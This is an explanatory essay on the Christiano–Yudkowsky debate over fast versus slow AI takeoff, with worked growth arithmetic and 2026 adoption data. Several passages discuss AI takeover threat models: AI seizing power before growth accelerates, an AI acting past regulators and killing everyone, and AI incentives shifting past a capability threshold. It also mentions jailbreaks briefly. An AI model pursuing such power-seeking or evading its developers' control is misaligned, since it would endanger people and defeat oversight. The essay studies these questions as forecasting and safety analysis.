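# Christiano's 2018 essay on AI takeoff speeds and Yudkowsky's 2021 rebuttal

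## The essay, the rebuttal and the debate they belong to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. AI safety researchers call the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones *takeoff*, and they have argued since at least 2008 about how long it will last. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure it from the first AI near human level to one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades.

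In February 2018 Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published "Takeoff speeds," an essay defending the slow view. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through the essay passage by passage in a chat channel and rejected nearly all of it. Christiano, who had by then left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, joined the channel the same night, and the two argued for about two hours.

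Christiano defines a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, notes in its textbook that this is slow only in comparison with a "fast" takeoff, not in the ordinary sense. In this dispute, a fast takeoff is one in which the decisive system arrives before weaker AI has transformed the economy. Some participants call the same two views "soft" and "hard" takeoff, and use "FOOM" for the very fast version, in which an AI improves itself at a runaway pace.

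### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky had already debated a version of this question with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. MIRI later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson opened on 12 November 2008 with a hypothetical company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements private and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He granted that bursts of mutual improvement happen, but said they usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

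The next day Hanson offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart, best known as the inventor of the computer mouse, saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. He assembled a team to do this, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small group was ever in a position to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson explained that before a tool works well, it needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do what UberTool could not.

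One failed team is weak evidence about machines that can redesign themselves, and Yudkowsky's answer addressed that difference. He proposed a factor he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity, together with the tendency of early wins to make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. One of his later posts is titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". An AI that improves AI would have far more recursivity than a team of engineers with better software.

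The blogger Scott Alexander, who read the debate as it happened, summarizes both positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In his summary, Hanson expected inventions to accumulate over decades or centuries, as in the Industrial Revolution, with no single moment when the change "happened". Yudkowsky, he says, expected researchers to build human-like AI, which would then reach superintelligence through more computing power and the AI's own contributions. The whole process would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

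Neither man persuaded the other. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post, according to the wiki entry that Dai and Crowley edited. Yudkowsky argued his side in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and in 2021 he repeatedly pointed to it as the kind of analysis he wanted from his opponents.

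Hanson's position lost ground over a somewhat separate question, which kind of AI would reach human level first. He expected it to be emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, which made his version of gradualism look less relevant. "The gradualist torch has passed to Paul Christiano," Alexander writes. Christiano shared Hanson's conclusion but disagreed with many of his more detailed claims, and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the case. For Christiano, that is the general point that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself and usually has a good share of the impact. This argument doesn't depend on any particular theory of what minds are made of.

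Christiano pointed his readers to the research group AI Impacts, which had looked into the same question and reached a similar view. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says the group has seen no convincing argument that a large jump in progress is more likely for AI than for technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare. It adds that many thinkers on the subject disagree and that the group considers the question open.

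Yudkowsky saw little difference between Christiano's gradualism and Hanson's. He wrote in 2021 that Christiano's essay seemed to come from "the same hostile universe that produced Robin Hanson's side" of the 2008 debate. Some of the heat in his reply comes from that earlier debate. He believed that events since 2008 had refuted Hanson, and he was exasperated to find people agreeing with what he took to be the same arguments.

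### An essay and a chat log

Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. Only the three short opening sections make a positive case, stating his view and the reason for it. He then takes up nine arguments that might lead someone to expect a fast takeoff and explains why none of them persuades him. He suspects that he does not yet understand the core intuitions behind fast takeoff and hopes that someone will spell them out. He therefore acknowledges that the list might be missing the important argument. The headings are as follows.

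1. "Slower takeoff means faster progress": the dispute is about the time before superintelligence, and on the slow view AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner.
2. "Operationalizing slow takeoff": Christiano turns his claim into a test about the growth of world output.
3. "The basic argument": before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would itself transform the world.
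4. "Humans vs. chimps": evolution was not optimizing chimpanzees to be useful, so the leap from them to humans is weak evidence about machines that people do optimize for usefulness.
5. "AGI will be a side-effect": Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily in it.
6. "Finding the secret sauce": a single hard-to-find insight might turn weak AI into very powerful AI, but he thinks such cases are uncommon in history.
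7. "Universality thresholds": past some point a system could learn to do anything, given enough time, and he expects designers to get past it early, with systems that are still weak.
8. "'Understanding' is discontinuous": a grasp of the world might "click" all at once; he does not yet understand this argument and is unsure there is anything in it.
9. "Deployment lag": current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, with AI in between that takes an intermediate time.
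10. "Recursive self-improvement": AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.
11. "Train vs. test": scaling up a newly trained model might cause a jump, but someone else can train a slightly worse model first.
12. "Discontinuities at 100% automation": output might leap when the last human leaves a process, but he expects that person to have been helping modestly by then, and not to have been a bottleneck.
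13. "The weight of evidence": the arguments might be weak singly and strong together; he replies that each is perfectly consistent with continuous change.

Yudkowsky's reply is a chat log. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had asked him to respond to the essay. At 16:52 on 14 September 2021, with time to fill, Yudkowsky wrote that he might "try liveblogging some" of it. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he pastes in a passage, types his reaction, and moves on to the next. He reached the thirteenth heading at 21:31. Christiano joined at 22:15, and they talked until 00:15. Yudkowsky added a longer afterthought the following afternoon. MIRI published the log on 22 November 2021.

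So the published rebuttal is a first draft, vivid and full of examples but very uneven. Yudkowsky repeatedly returns to chimpanzees and humans, but gives the twelfth heading a single sentence, in which he says it has little to do with his worldview. In the discussion of universality, he says he has no idea why Christiano is making the argument. Toward the end he more or less apologizes for the tone. "I am tired. I have lost a lot of hope," he writes, and he says that he no longer has the energy for calm arguments. A reader therefore cannot safely conclude that he had nothing better to offer where he is brief or dismissive, or that he had worked a point through that evening because he sounds confident. Christiano's live answers are just as rough, and he had no chance to revise them in light of the full critique.

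MIRI left the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw" (MIRI's overview of the series, 2021) so that outsiders could see what such disagreements look like from the inside. The series opens with two conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, one on how hard it is to align an AI (to make it reliably pursue what its makers intend) and one on how AI gains capabilities. The exchange about "Takeoff speeds" is the third conversation and the first about takeoff. Christiano and Yudkowsky continued it in further dialogues that autumn.

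### What they agree on

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about which takeoff scenario should be the default and how firmly to hold it, but their views are much closer than they first appear. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. In the essay's section on self-improvement, he writes that people can use powerful AI to develop better AI and that "This will lead to runaway growth." Alexander, after talking to him, reports that he gives the fast version about a one in three chance, and comments that "holder of the gradualist torch" is a relative position. Christiano has separately put the probability of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes at perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

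Both also think AI could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone and says so repeatedly in the log. Christiano is less sure of the outcome, but in the same conversation he talks about "the end times" and what might happen "before doom". When Yudkowsky questions the use of learning the truth six months ahead, Christiano answers that he cares a lot about those six months.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens before the most powerful AI exists. In the comments under the transcript, Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". He described Christiano's as one in which growth continues smoothly until the growth itself brings the world to an equally smooth end. He noted that two people with these views may well make the same forecasts for the next few years, since both will extend current trends for as long as those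 trends last.

MIRI's summary of the debate adds that the two disagreed about where the technology stood in 2021. According to the summary, Christiano held that people essentially had AGI technology already, in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and needed only to scale it up steadily over the coming decades. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that its discovery would come as a surprise and produce a system that could very quickly save or destroy the world. The summary comes from Yudkowsky's own institute and makes Christiano sound a little more certain than he does in the log. It still helps explain why they interpreted GPT-3 differently. Christiano saw it as an early point on the curve of progress toward AGI, while Yudkowsky thought it might not be on that curve.

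### Why the speed mattered to them

The best way to work on AI safety now depends on whether takeoff will be slow or fast. In Alexander's account of the reasoning, a slow takeoff would make it obvious that something enormous was under way before the situation became desperate. Researchers could test AIs slightly below human level, and governments would have time to get involved. But nobody would be in charge, and the outcome would depend on competing states and companies, so the useful preparation is to build the capacity to steer them. In a fast takeoff, most people would still think transformative AI was thirty years off when it arrived. Researchers would need to have the theory ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever had the first such system would control what happened next.

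CeSIA gives the example of "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a language model to break its safety rules. When users find one, the developer can patch it in the next version. That approach might keep working in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one developers might have to prevent every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before they had a patch.

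Cotton-Barratt and Ord see a few reasons to expect a better outcome from a slow takeoff, among them that safety researchers working far in advance do not know what form AI will take. Christiano was more guarded. He agreed with a reader of the essay that neither a slow nor a fast takeoff is strictly easier to handle, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. Even his slow takeoff lasts just a few years, and he warned that people could easily "drop the ball" in that time unless they had prepared.

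Yudkowsky doubted that the extra warning would help much. Christiano had written that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky, writing in the second year of the Covid-19 pandemic, asked whether that meant freaking out the way the world was over Covid, with regulators still moving slowly and rich countries making little effort to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He thought people who worry about AI were imagining that the public would react to the shock as they themselves would. Several times in the log, he granted for the sake of argument that weaker AI might first make a lot of money or even double the economy, then asked how that would change the outcome.

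## The claim that AI transforms the economy first

Christiano opens "Takeoff speeds" with the counterintuitive claim that AI changes the world sooner if takeoff is slow. If weaker AI transforms industries first, AI will have had more effect by the time superintelligence arrives than if it had done little until just before then.

### Two ways to draw the curves

A reader of the essay drew this as a graph, which several other readers singled out as the clearest statement of the idea. It plots AI's effect on the world against time, with a "fast" curve and a "slow" curve that reach the top at the same moment, when superintelligence arrives. The fast curve stays near zero until just before that moment, then rises almost vertically. The slow curve starts climbing years earlier, so it stays above the fast curve until they meet. Alexander remarks in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* that a slow takeoff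 is in this sense necessarily the faster one.

Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. He objected that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable can't be held fixed across different views of how intelligence scales. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to be further in the future. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast one peaks, climbs gently, and peaks later.

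Which graph is correct depends on whether the forecasters being compared agree on when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose two forecasters both expect it in 2045, but only one thinks weaker AI will transform the economy first. That forecaster expects more change by 2040, as Christiano's graph shows. Now suppose one forecaster expects somebody to stumble on a compact recipe for intelligence in 2035, while the other expects a long accumulation of improvements to produce superintelligence in 2055. Yudkowsky's graph is correct for this pair, because the forecaster who believes in a fast takeoff also expects superintelligence twenty years sooner.

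Christiano wanted to know what kind of world the first extremely powerful AI will appear in, so it is reasonable to hold its arrival date fixed. But readers may take "sooner" to mean an earlier calendar date. His claim is true in that sense only if a person's view of takeoff is unrelated to how long they expect to wait for superintelligence, and for many people in this debate the two are closely connected.

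Yudkowsky also objected to the same passage's description of fast takeoff as a world in which annual growth jumps from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. He replied that this was not his view. In the log of his discussion with Christiano, he gives his main forecast as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Under that forecast, the economy never grows at 3,000 percent because everyone dies first.

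### The doubling test

Christiano defines slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. He chose this definition so that events could show whether a takeoff was slow. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

If output grows by a fraction g every year, it doubles after n years when (1 + g)^n = 2, so a doubling time of n years means an annual growth rate of g = 2^(1/n) − 1.

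| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The first row is roughly the present, since world output doubles about every 25 years according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano therefore predicts that the world economy will grow at about six times its current rate for several years before growth becomes truly explosive. In his sketch, AI that is "merely very powerful" brings growth of perhaps 50 percent a year, and incredibly powerful AI later brings 100 percent. He guesses that years separate the two, rather than months or decades.

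The word "complete" means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap and output never shrank, any doubling during 2040 would also count as a doubling over the four years from 2037 to 2040, and the test would be trivial. One reader of the essay at first took the test to be true by definition for this reason.

Here are two invented paths, each ending in a year when output doubles. The figures are percentage growth in each year.

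| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Path B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 100 |

Path A passes because output grows by a factor of 1.16 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 1.30, or about 2.26, over years 4 to 7, and the first one-year doubling does not begin until year 10. Path B fails because even its fastest four years before the final leap, years 6 to 9, multiply output by only 1.07 × 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.30, or about 1.76.

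On Path B, economic growth triples over a few years, then reaches 15 percent and then 30. Anyone reading a newspaper would know that something enormous was happening, yet Path B counts as a fast takeoff. The test is therefore stricter than the idea behind it, which was that extremely powerful AI will arrive in a world that has already become strange.

Yudkowsky's forecast fails the test by a much wider margin. If his 5 percent growth continued, output would take about fourteen years to double. He meant 5 percent as the current rate, which he was recalling from memory and Christiano later corrected to 3 or 4 percent, so he was forecasting no acceleration. Yudkowsky was willing to argue on Christiano's terms as long as an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He thought it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come before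 that.

Yudkowsky expected the growth figures to look unremarkable because he thinks world output moves back toward its trend however much it is disturbed. An invention that would raise output sharply runs into shortages, habits and rules, and growth continues much as before. But an AI that builds its own microscopic factories, without needing customers or permits, could leave the trend permanently.

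### Whether people will already be alarmed

Christiano cared about growth mainly for its implications for everything else. He expected people to be frightened before the most dangerous systems exist, and Yudkowsky used Covid to question how much that fear would achieve. Yudkowsky conceded that one could say the world was "freaking out" about the pandemic, but he said politicians were not even discussing the measures that an effective altruist would have taken at once. Many of the essay's readers belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and he suspected them of enjoying the thought of a day when a big event proves them right and politicians suddenly consider all their favorite policies.

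Yudkowsky added, correctly, that none of this was an argument about hard or soft takeoff as such. The pandemic did alarm people, as Christiano would have predicted. It is evidence about how well alarm leads to useful action, and a person could accept Christiano's whole economic forecast while sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism about that.

Yudkowsky and Christiano each described what a world going "crazy" over AI would look like. Yudkowsky imagined many people nervously wondering in private whether he had been right, while nobody respectable would say so aloud. Christiano imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip manufacturing expanding so much that it bids up the price of its inputs, and AI companies using their soaring valuations to fund still more research. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development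 and around $100 billion on computer hardware research. He was betting on something more like trillions, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Google made up about 1 percent of the US economy, and in this scenario Google and its peers would make up 10 to 20 percent.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano meant valuations higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's, since both had shot up without much effect on housing or steel. Christiano didn't expect steel production to rise either. He thought it would probably hold steady, and might fall, as manufacturers put their new capacity into computers. He expected the boom to begin in the industries that supply AI, so an observer who watched only houses and steel could miss it for some time.

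### Deployment lag and the regulatory objection

One argument for fast takeoff starts from the fact that businesses take years to adopt a new technology. While companies are still working out how to use this year's AI, researchers are building something much better. If they eventually build an AI that can deploy itself without waiting for anyone, the weaker systems before it may not have had time to affect the growth figures.

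Christiano answers that the delay in deploying AI also shrinks gradually, so moderately powerful AI takes a moderate amount of time to deploy. In a later conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who went on to work at OpenAI, Christiano gave examples of how AI products could be developed much faster than earlier products. Companies could then deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived.

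On this view, the delay depends on how capable the AI is. Yudkowsky instead attributed most of it to slow adoption, regulation and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries". He said governments could already raise world output enormously by opening their borders to workers and letting people build houses. They forbid both, and he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too.

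Yudkowsky gave several more examples of how regulation and other barriers could limit AI's economic effects before AGI. He thought flawless machine translation could well arrive years before AGI, but language is only one of the barriers to trade, migration and hiring across borders. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. In his view, airplanes and medical technology cost what they do mainly because of regulation. A company whose technology was about to end the world could also use it to build a truly self-driving car, but regulatory approval would take a few years longer than humanity had left. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky has seriously said AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a truly self-driving car.

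On this account, the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. Yudkowsky's example was digital money. Regulators had blocked e-gold, an early online currency, so a version that was 10 percent better would have been worth nothing. Bitcoin escaped regulators for long enough to grow to a trillion dollars. He asked Christiano what AI could transform under such rules, unless it was powerful enough to bring down the governments that made them.

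Christiano answered by listing factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and the many other things that go into a data center. He noted that "factories" alone covered a thousand different things. He agreed that some jurisdictions might refuse to build, but thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world does reject open borders. He said that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes, with a precision that humans could never achieve if they were trying to coordinate.

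World output could double in four years even if most of the economy restricted AI. Suppose that a quarter of world output comes from places and industries that let AI build freely, and that this quarter grows by 50 percent a year while the rest grows by 3 percent. After four years, the first part has grown about fivefold and total output has slightly more than doubled. If only a tenth of the economy is open in this way, that tenth has to grow by about 77 percent a year for the total to double in the same time. Christiano therefore needs a few large economies to permit extremely fast industrial growth for four years, and for those years to pass before a much more powerful AI appears. He doesn't need governments to relax their rules on housing, medicine and air travel. Yudkowsky's examples show convincingly that large parts of the economy will resist, but not that nearly all of it will. Open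 borders are a weak guide to the rest, because a country that builds more solar panels or chip plants than its neighbors gains an advantage that its government can easily see.

Real statistics would favor Christiano less than this calculation does, because an industry counts for less in measured total output as its products become cheaper. One reader of the essay illustrated this with a fixed basket of goods. If AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper and doesn't change the rest, the basket costs 55 percent of its old price and output rises by about 82 percent. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, output still only doubles. A few industries that AI barely improves can therefore hold down measured growth even while AI transforms the others.

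### Output as a measure of takeoff

Kokotajlo has argued that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the "point of no return", the time after which people can no longer do much to reduce the danger from AI, and he thinks it could easily come before growth accelerates. New AI abilities would speed up growth only after a delay. A different set of abilities might be enough to seize power, after its own delay, and he sees no strong reason for faster growth and the seizure of power to happen at the same time. He compares this to European conquest, in which European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans by 1700, yet world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano considered this argument and still expected growth to accelerate first.

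Tom Davidson, another researcher on takeoff speeds, avoids the problem by asking how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of jobs to AI that could automate all of them. "Could" means that the AI is capable enough in principle, whether or not any company has adapted it to the work. Davidson's measure therefore leaves out the regulators and slow-moving firms that are central to much of Yudkowsky's objection. But it is also less useful for answering Christiano's original question of whether the world will have changed visibly by then.

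In 2023 Christiano proposed tracking AI revenue, which changes long before world output does. If takeoff is slow, general-purpose AI should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive; a fast takeoff would start at some lower figure, but nobody has said how much lower. Christiano supposed that a believer in fast takeoff might spread the odds for that figure evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. Each tenfold rise in revenue would then cover a sixth of the range. He guessed that revenue from large deep learning systems would be about $1 billion in 2023, a third of the way through. The chance of reaching that level before growth became explosive was only two in three under the fast view but certain under the slow view, so reaching it should shift the odds toward slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Revenue of $100 billion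 a year would be two-thirds of the way through the range.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who leans toward a fast takeoff, rejected the forecast that Christiano had written for him. He did not regard current language models as early versions of AGI, so he could no more use his theory of AGI to predict their sales than use the conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium. He also argued that everyone had always known ordinary software could earn a billion dollars. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect *some* limit on what lesser AI will achieve first, because if lesser AI transforms the world, that is a slow takeoff. That reply seems logically right to me, but it doesn't justify the even spread.

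 A believer in fast takeoff who puts the ceiling at several trillion dollars has little to explain away at $100 billion.

### Growth and adoption in late 2026

World output so far shows no sign of the four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires. On 4 December 2026 the OECD projected world growth of 3.2 percent for 2026 and 3.3 percent for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). In October the International Monetary Fund had forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Four years of 3.3 percent growth would raise output by about 14 percent, well short of the 100 percent needed for a doubling.

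AI is contributing to that growth, largely through what companies spend on building it. The OECD said that the boom in AI investment, and the extra production and trade along AI's supply chains, had boosted the world economy. This is the kind of activity on Christiano's list, though on a far smaller scale than he had in mind, and it counts as output whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. The OECD also estimated that using AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Even if the full 0.6 points were added to the OECD's growth forecast, the world economy would take about eighteen years to double.

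Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary greatly by survey. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the US Census Bureau's regular survey found 3.7 percent in September 2023 and about 10 percent by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any part of the business. The figure jumped to about 18 percent, so the earlier and later numbers are not comparable. On the new question, use rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is much higher among large firms, at 40.7 percent of those with 250 or more employees, according to Willison's chart of the same survey in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

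Other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives a figure of 55.9 percent for that month from the payments company Ramp, which counts only businesses in its own transaction data. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Census figure is probably the best guide to AI use among ordinary American businesses.

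Christiano's test depends more on how much those businesses do with AI, and so far most do little. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the executives' firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Those who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. As a group, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, far below 19 percent a year. The OECD also found that fewer than one person in ten uses AI at work every day, and that most firms with AI have yet to reorganize their business around it.

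These findings show slow adoption inside companies, which is part of Yudkowsky's explanation, but they provide little evidence about the laws and permits he talked about most. They also do not settle the larger dispute. Yudkowsky predicted 3 percent growth for the years before the end, but Christiano would also expect it if takeoff were still some way off, as would someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy.

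Commenting on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, Kokotajlo argued that rapid progress in AI makes a *fast* takeoff more likely by Christiano's definition. He expects superintelligence to double world output in a year or less. Takeoff is slow only if weaker systems first spread through the economy for long enough to double its output, and they can't do that if superintelligence is only a few years away.

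World output grew by roughly 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026. For a four-year doubling to finish by the end of 2028, output would have to grow by about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. For one to finish by the end of 2029, it would have to grow by about 25 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. Anyone who expects superintelligence to start doubling the economy before 2030 is therefore almost committed to a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, even if AI itself improves gradually. Yudkowsky relied on this link between a short wait and a fast takeoff when he redrew the curves.

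Christiano accepts much of this. During the debate he said that if AI were building structures around the sun by 2025, some important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed and he wouldn't trust it much. Kokotajlo reports him saying in conversation that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. Christiano responded to the tension between a slow takeoff and an early AGI mostly by doubting that AGI would come early, whereas Kokotajlo mostly came to doubt that takeoff would be slow.

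## The argument that a slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy before superintelligence arrives because of a short argument, which has three steps.

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
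3. So the large effects begin before the incredibly intelligent AI exists, and they build up gradually.

A single slightly worse AI would not be enough for the third step, since it would only bring the upheaval forward a little, so Christiano has to repeat the reasoning. The slightly worse AI had a slightly worse predecessor too, and so on back to systems that hardly matter. If every system in this chain has almost as much effect as the next, the effect must have grown gradually. But the three steps don't establish how long that growth took. The chain could span twenty years or one week, and the world economy would have time to double only in the first case.

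Christiano thinks most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky hardly disputes the first step. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, he grants that people can usually find a slightly worse predecessor if they look hard enough, but he thinks it will often be irrelevant. Its results may not be exciting enough for a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. He calls the second step "massively invalid".

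### Technology, ability and effect

Yudkowsky separates three things that "slightly worse" could describe. A system's technology is the ideas, code and hardware that went into it. Its ability is what it can do, such as how well it plays Go or writes software. Its effect is how much it changes the world, in money, output or military power. A predecessor can have nearly the same technology but hardly any of the ability, or nearly the same ability but hardly any of the effect.

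Yudkowsky denies that a precursor with nineteen of an AI's twenty critical insights must have 95 percent of that AI's intelligence. It would if each insight added a twentieth of the ability, but it could do nothing if the system needed all twenty to work at all. We can't tell from the number of insights alone which case is closer to the truth. He cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he says contained little that was new but still broke the trend in playing strength. He makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

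A smooth rise in ability need not produce a smooth rise in effect. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, led to AlphaFold 2, but Yudkowsky points out that only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. He thought neither had had much effect outside the laboratory by 2021. He adds that an AI's incentives may change abruptly once its abilities pass a threshold, so that it starts acting in ways weaker versions never did.

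Yudkowsky's nuclear example is the first pile to sustain a chain reaction, which physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. In a pile, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction grows if the pile is above a critical point and otherwise dies out. Yudkowsky says there was an almost critical pile one hour earlier. People had also built other nuclear systems before then, but those produced very little net power. So a slightly worse pile did come first, as Christiano's first step requires, but it was useless as a source of energy.

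The pile is a good counterexample to the argument's logic, but a less reliable guide to how technologies develop. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* distinguishes the speed of the reaction inside a single explosion from the leap from earlier explosives to nuclear weapons. Earlier explosives also worked by chain reactions, though chemical ones. The leap seems to have come from switching to nuclear energy, which is naturally on a very different scale from chemical energy, with no alternatives in between. AI Impacts sees no obvious counterpart to this in AI. Yudkowsky believes there is one, drawing his reasons mostly from human evolution.

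Yudkowsky's business examples are Amazon and Bitcoin. He asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value. He also asks which cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin, and handled a tenth as many transactions. He knows of neither, and says he has trouble thinking of any clear case that fits Christiano's pattern.

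These two examples show that a near miss can end up with almost nothing, but they don't show that the winner's effect was sudden. Amazon and Bitcoin were each once a tenth of their present size, and Bitcoin, which started in 2009, took about twelve years to reach a trillion dollars. Other retailers had years to notice Amazon. If AI followed the same pattern, one developer might take nearly all the gains, but everyone would still see the effect build up. Yudkowsky could answer that Amazon and Bitcoin grew only as fast as people adopted them, while a sufficiently powerful AI wouldn't have to wait for customers. That may be true of AI, but he would need other evidence to support it.

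Yudkowsky presented such cases only as possibilities, and asked readers not to assume that his worldview depends on any one of them. In each, a precursor has 95 percent of the code but far less than 95 percent of the effect. They show that Christiano's second step doesn't hold for every technology, but Christiano only needs it to hold for AI. He thinks it probably does, because large jumps are rare in technology generally. The two men therefore also disagree about which technologies AI resembles.

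### A task with twenty steps

A steady improvement can have a very uneven result. As an invented example, suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI completes each step with probability *r*, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability *r*^20.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
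| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An AI that gets 80 percent of the steps right is nearly worthless for the task as a whole. Raising its accuracy on each step from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the success rate for the whole task. Yudkowsky has this kind of relationship in mind when he says that a precursor with most of the technology may have little of the impact.

Christiano can point out that the curve has no gap. Every success rate between 1 and 82 percent corresponds to some reliability, and an AI whose reliability improves continuously passes through all of them. The important question is how long this takes. If engineers halve the failure rate per step every year, going from 80 to 99 percent reliability takes a little over four years, and people have time to find uses for the mediocre versions. If they halve it every month, this takes a little over four months. The curve is equally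 steep in both cases, but only the first resembles a slow takeoff.

The value of a mediocre version also depends on how much damage its failures do. If people can easily check the result and let the AI try again, it is useful early. On a 20-step task, an AI that is 95 percent reliable per step has about a 74 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. But if failures can't be undone and each one loses as much money as a success earns, using the AI loses money until it succeeds more than half the time, which takes about 96.6 percent reliability per step. The economic effect is then zero for most of the time that reliability is improving, and rises quickly afterwards. Christiano's argument therefore works best for jobs like drafting text or code, where a person can throw away a bad result.

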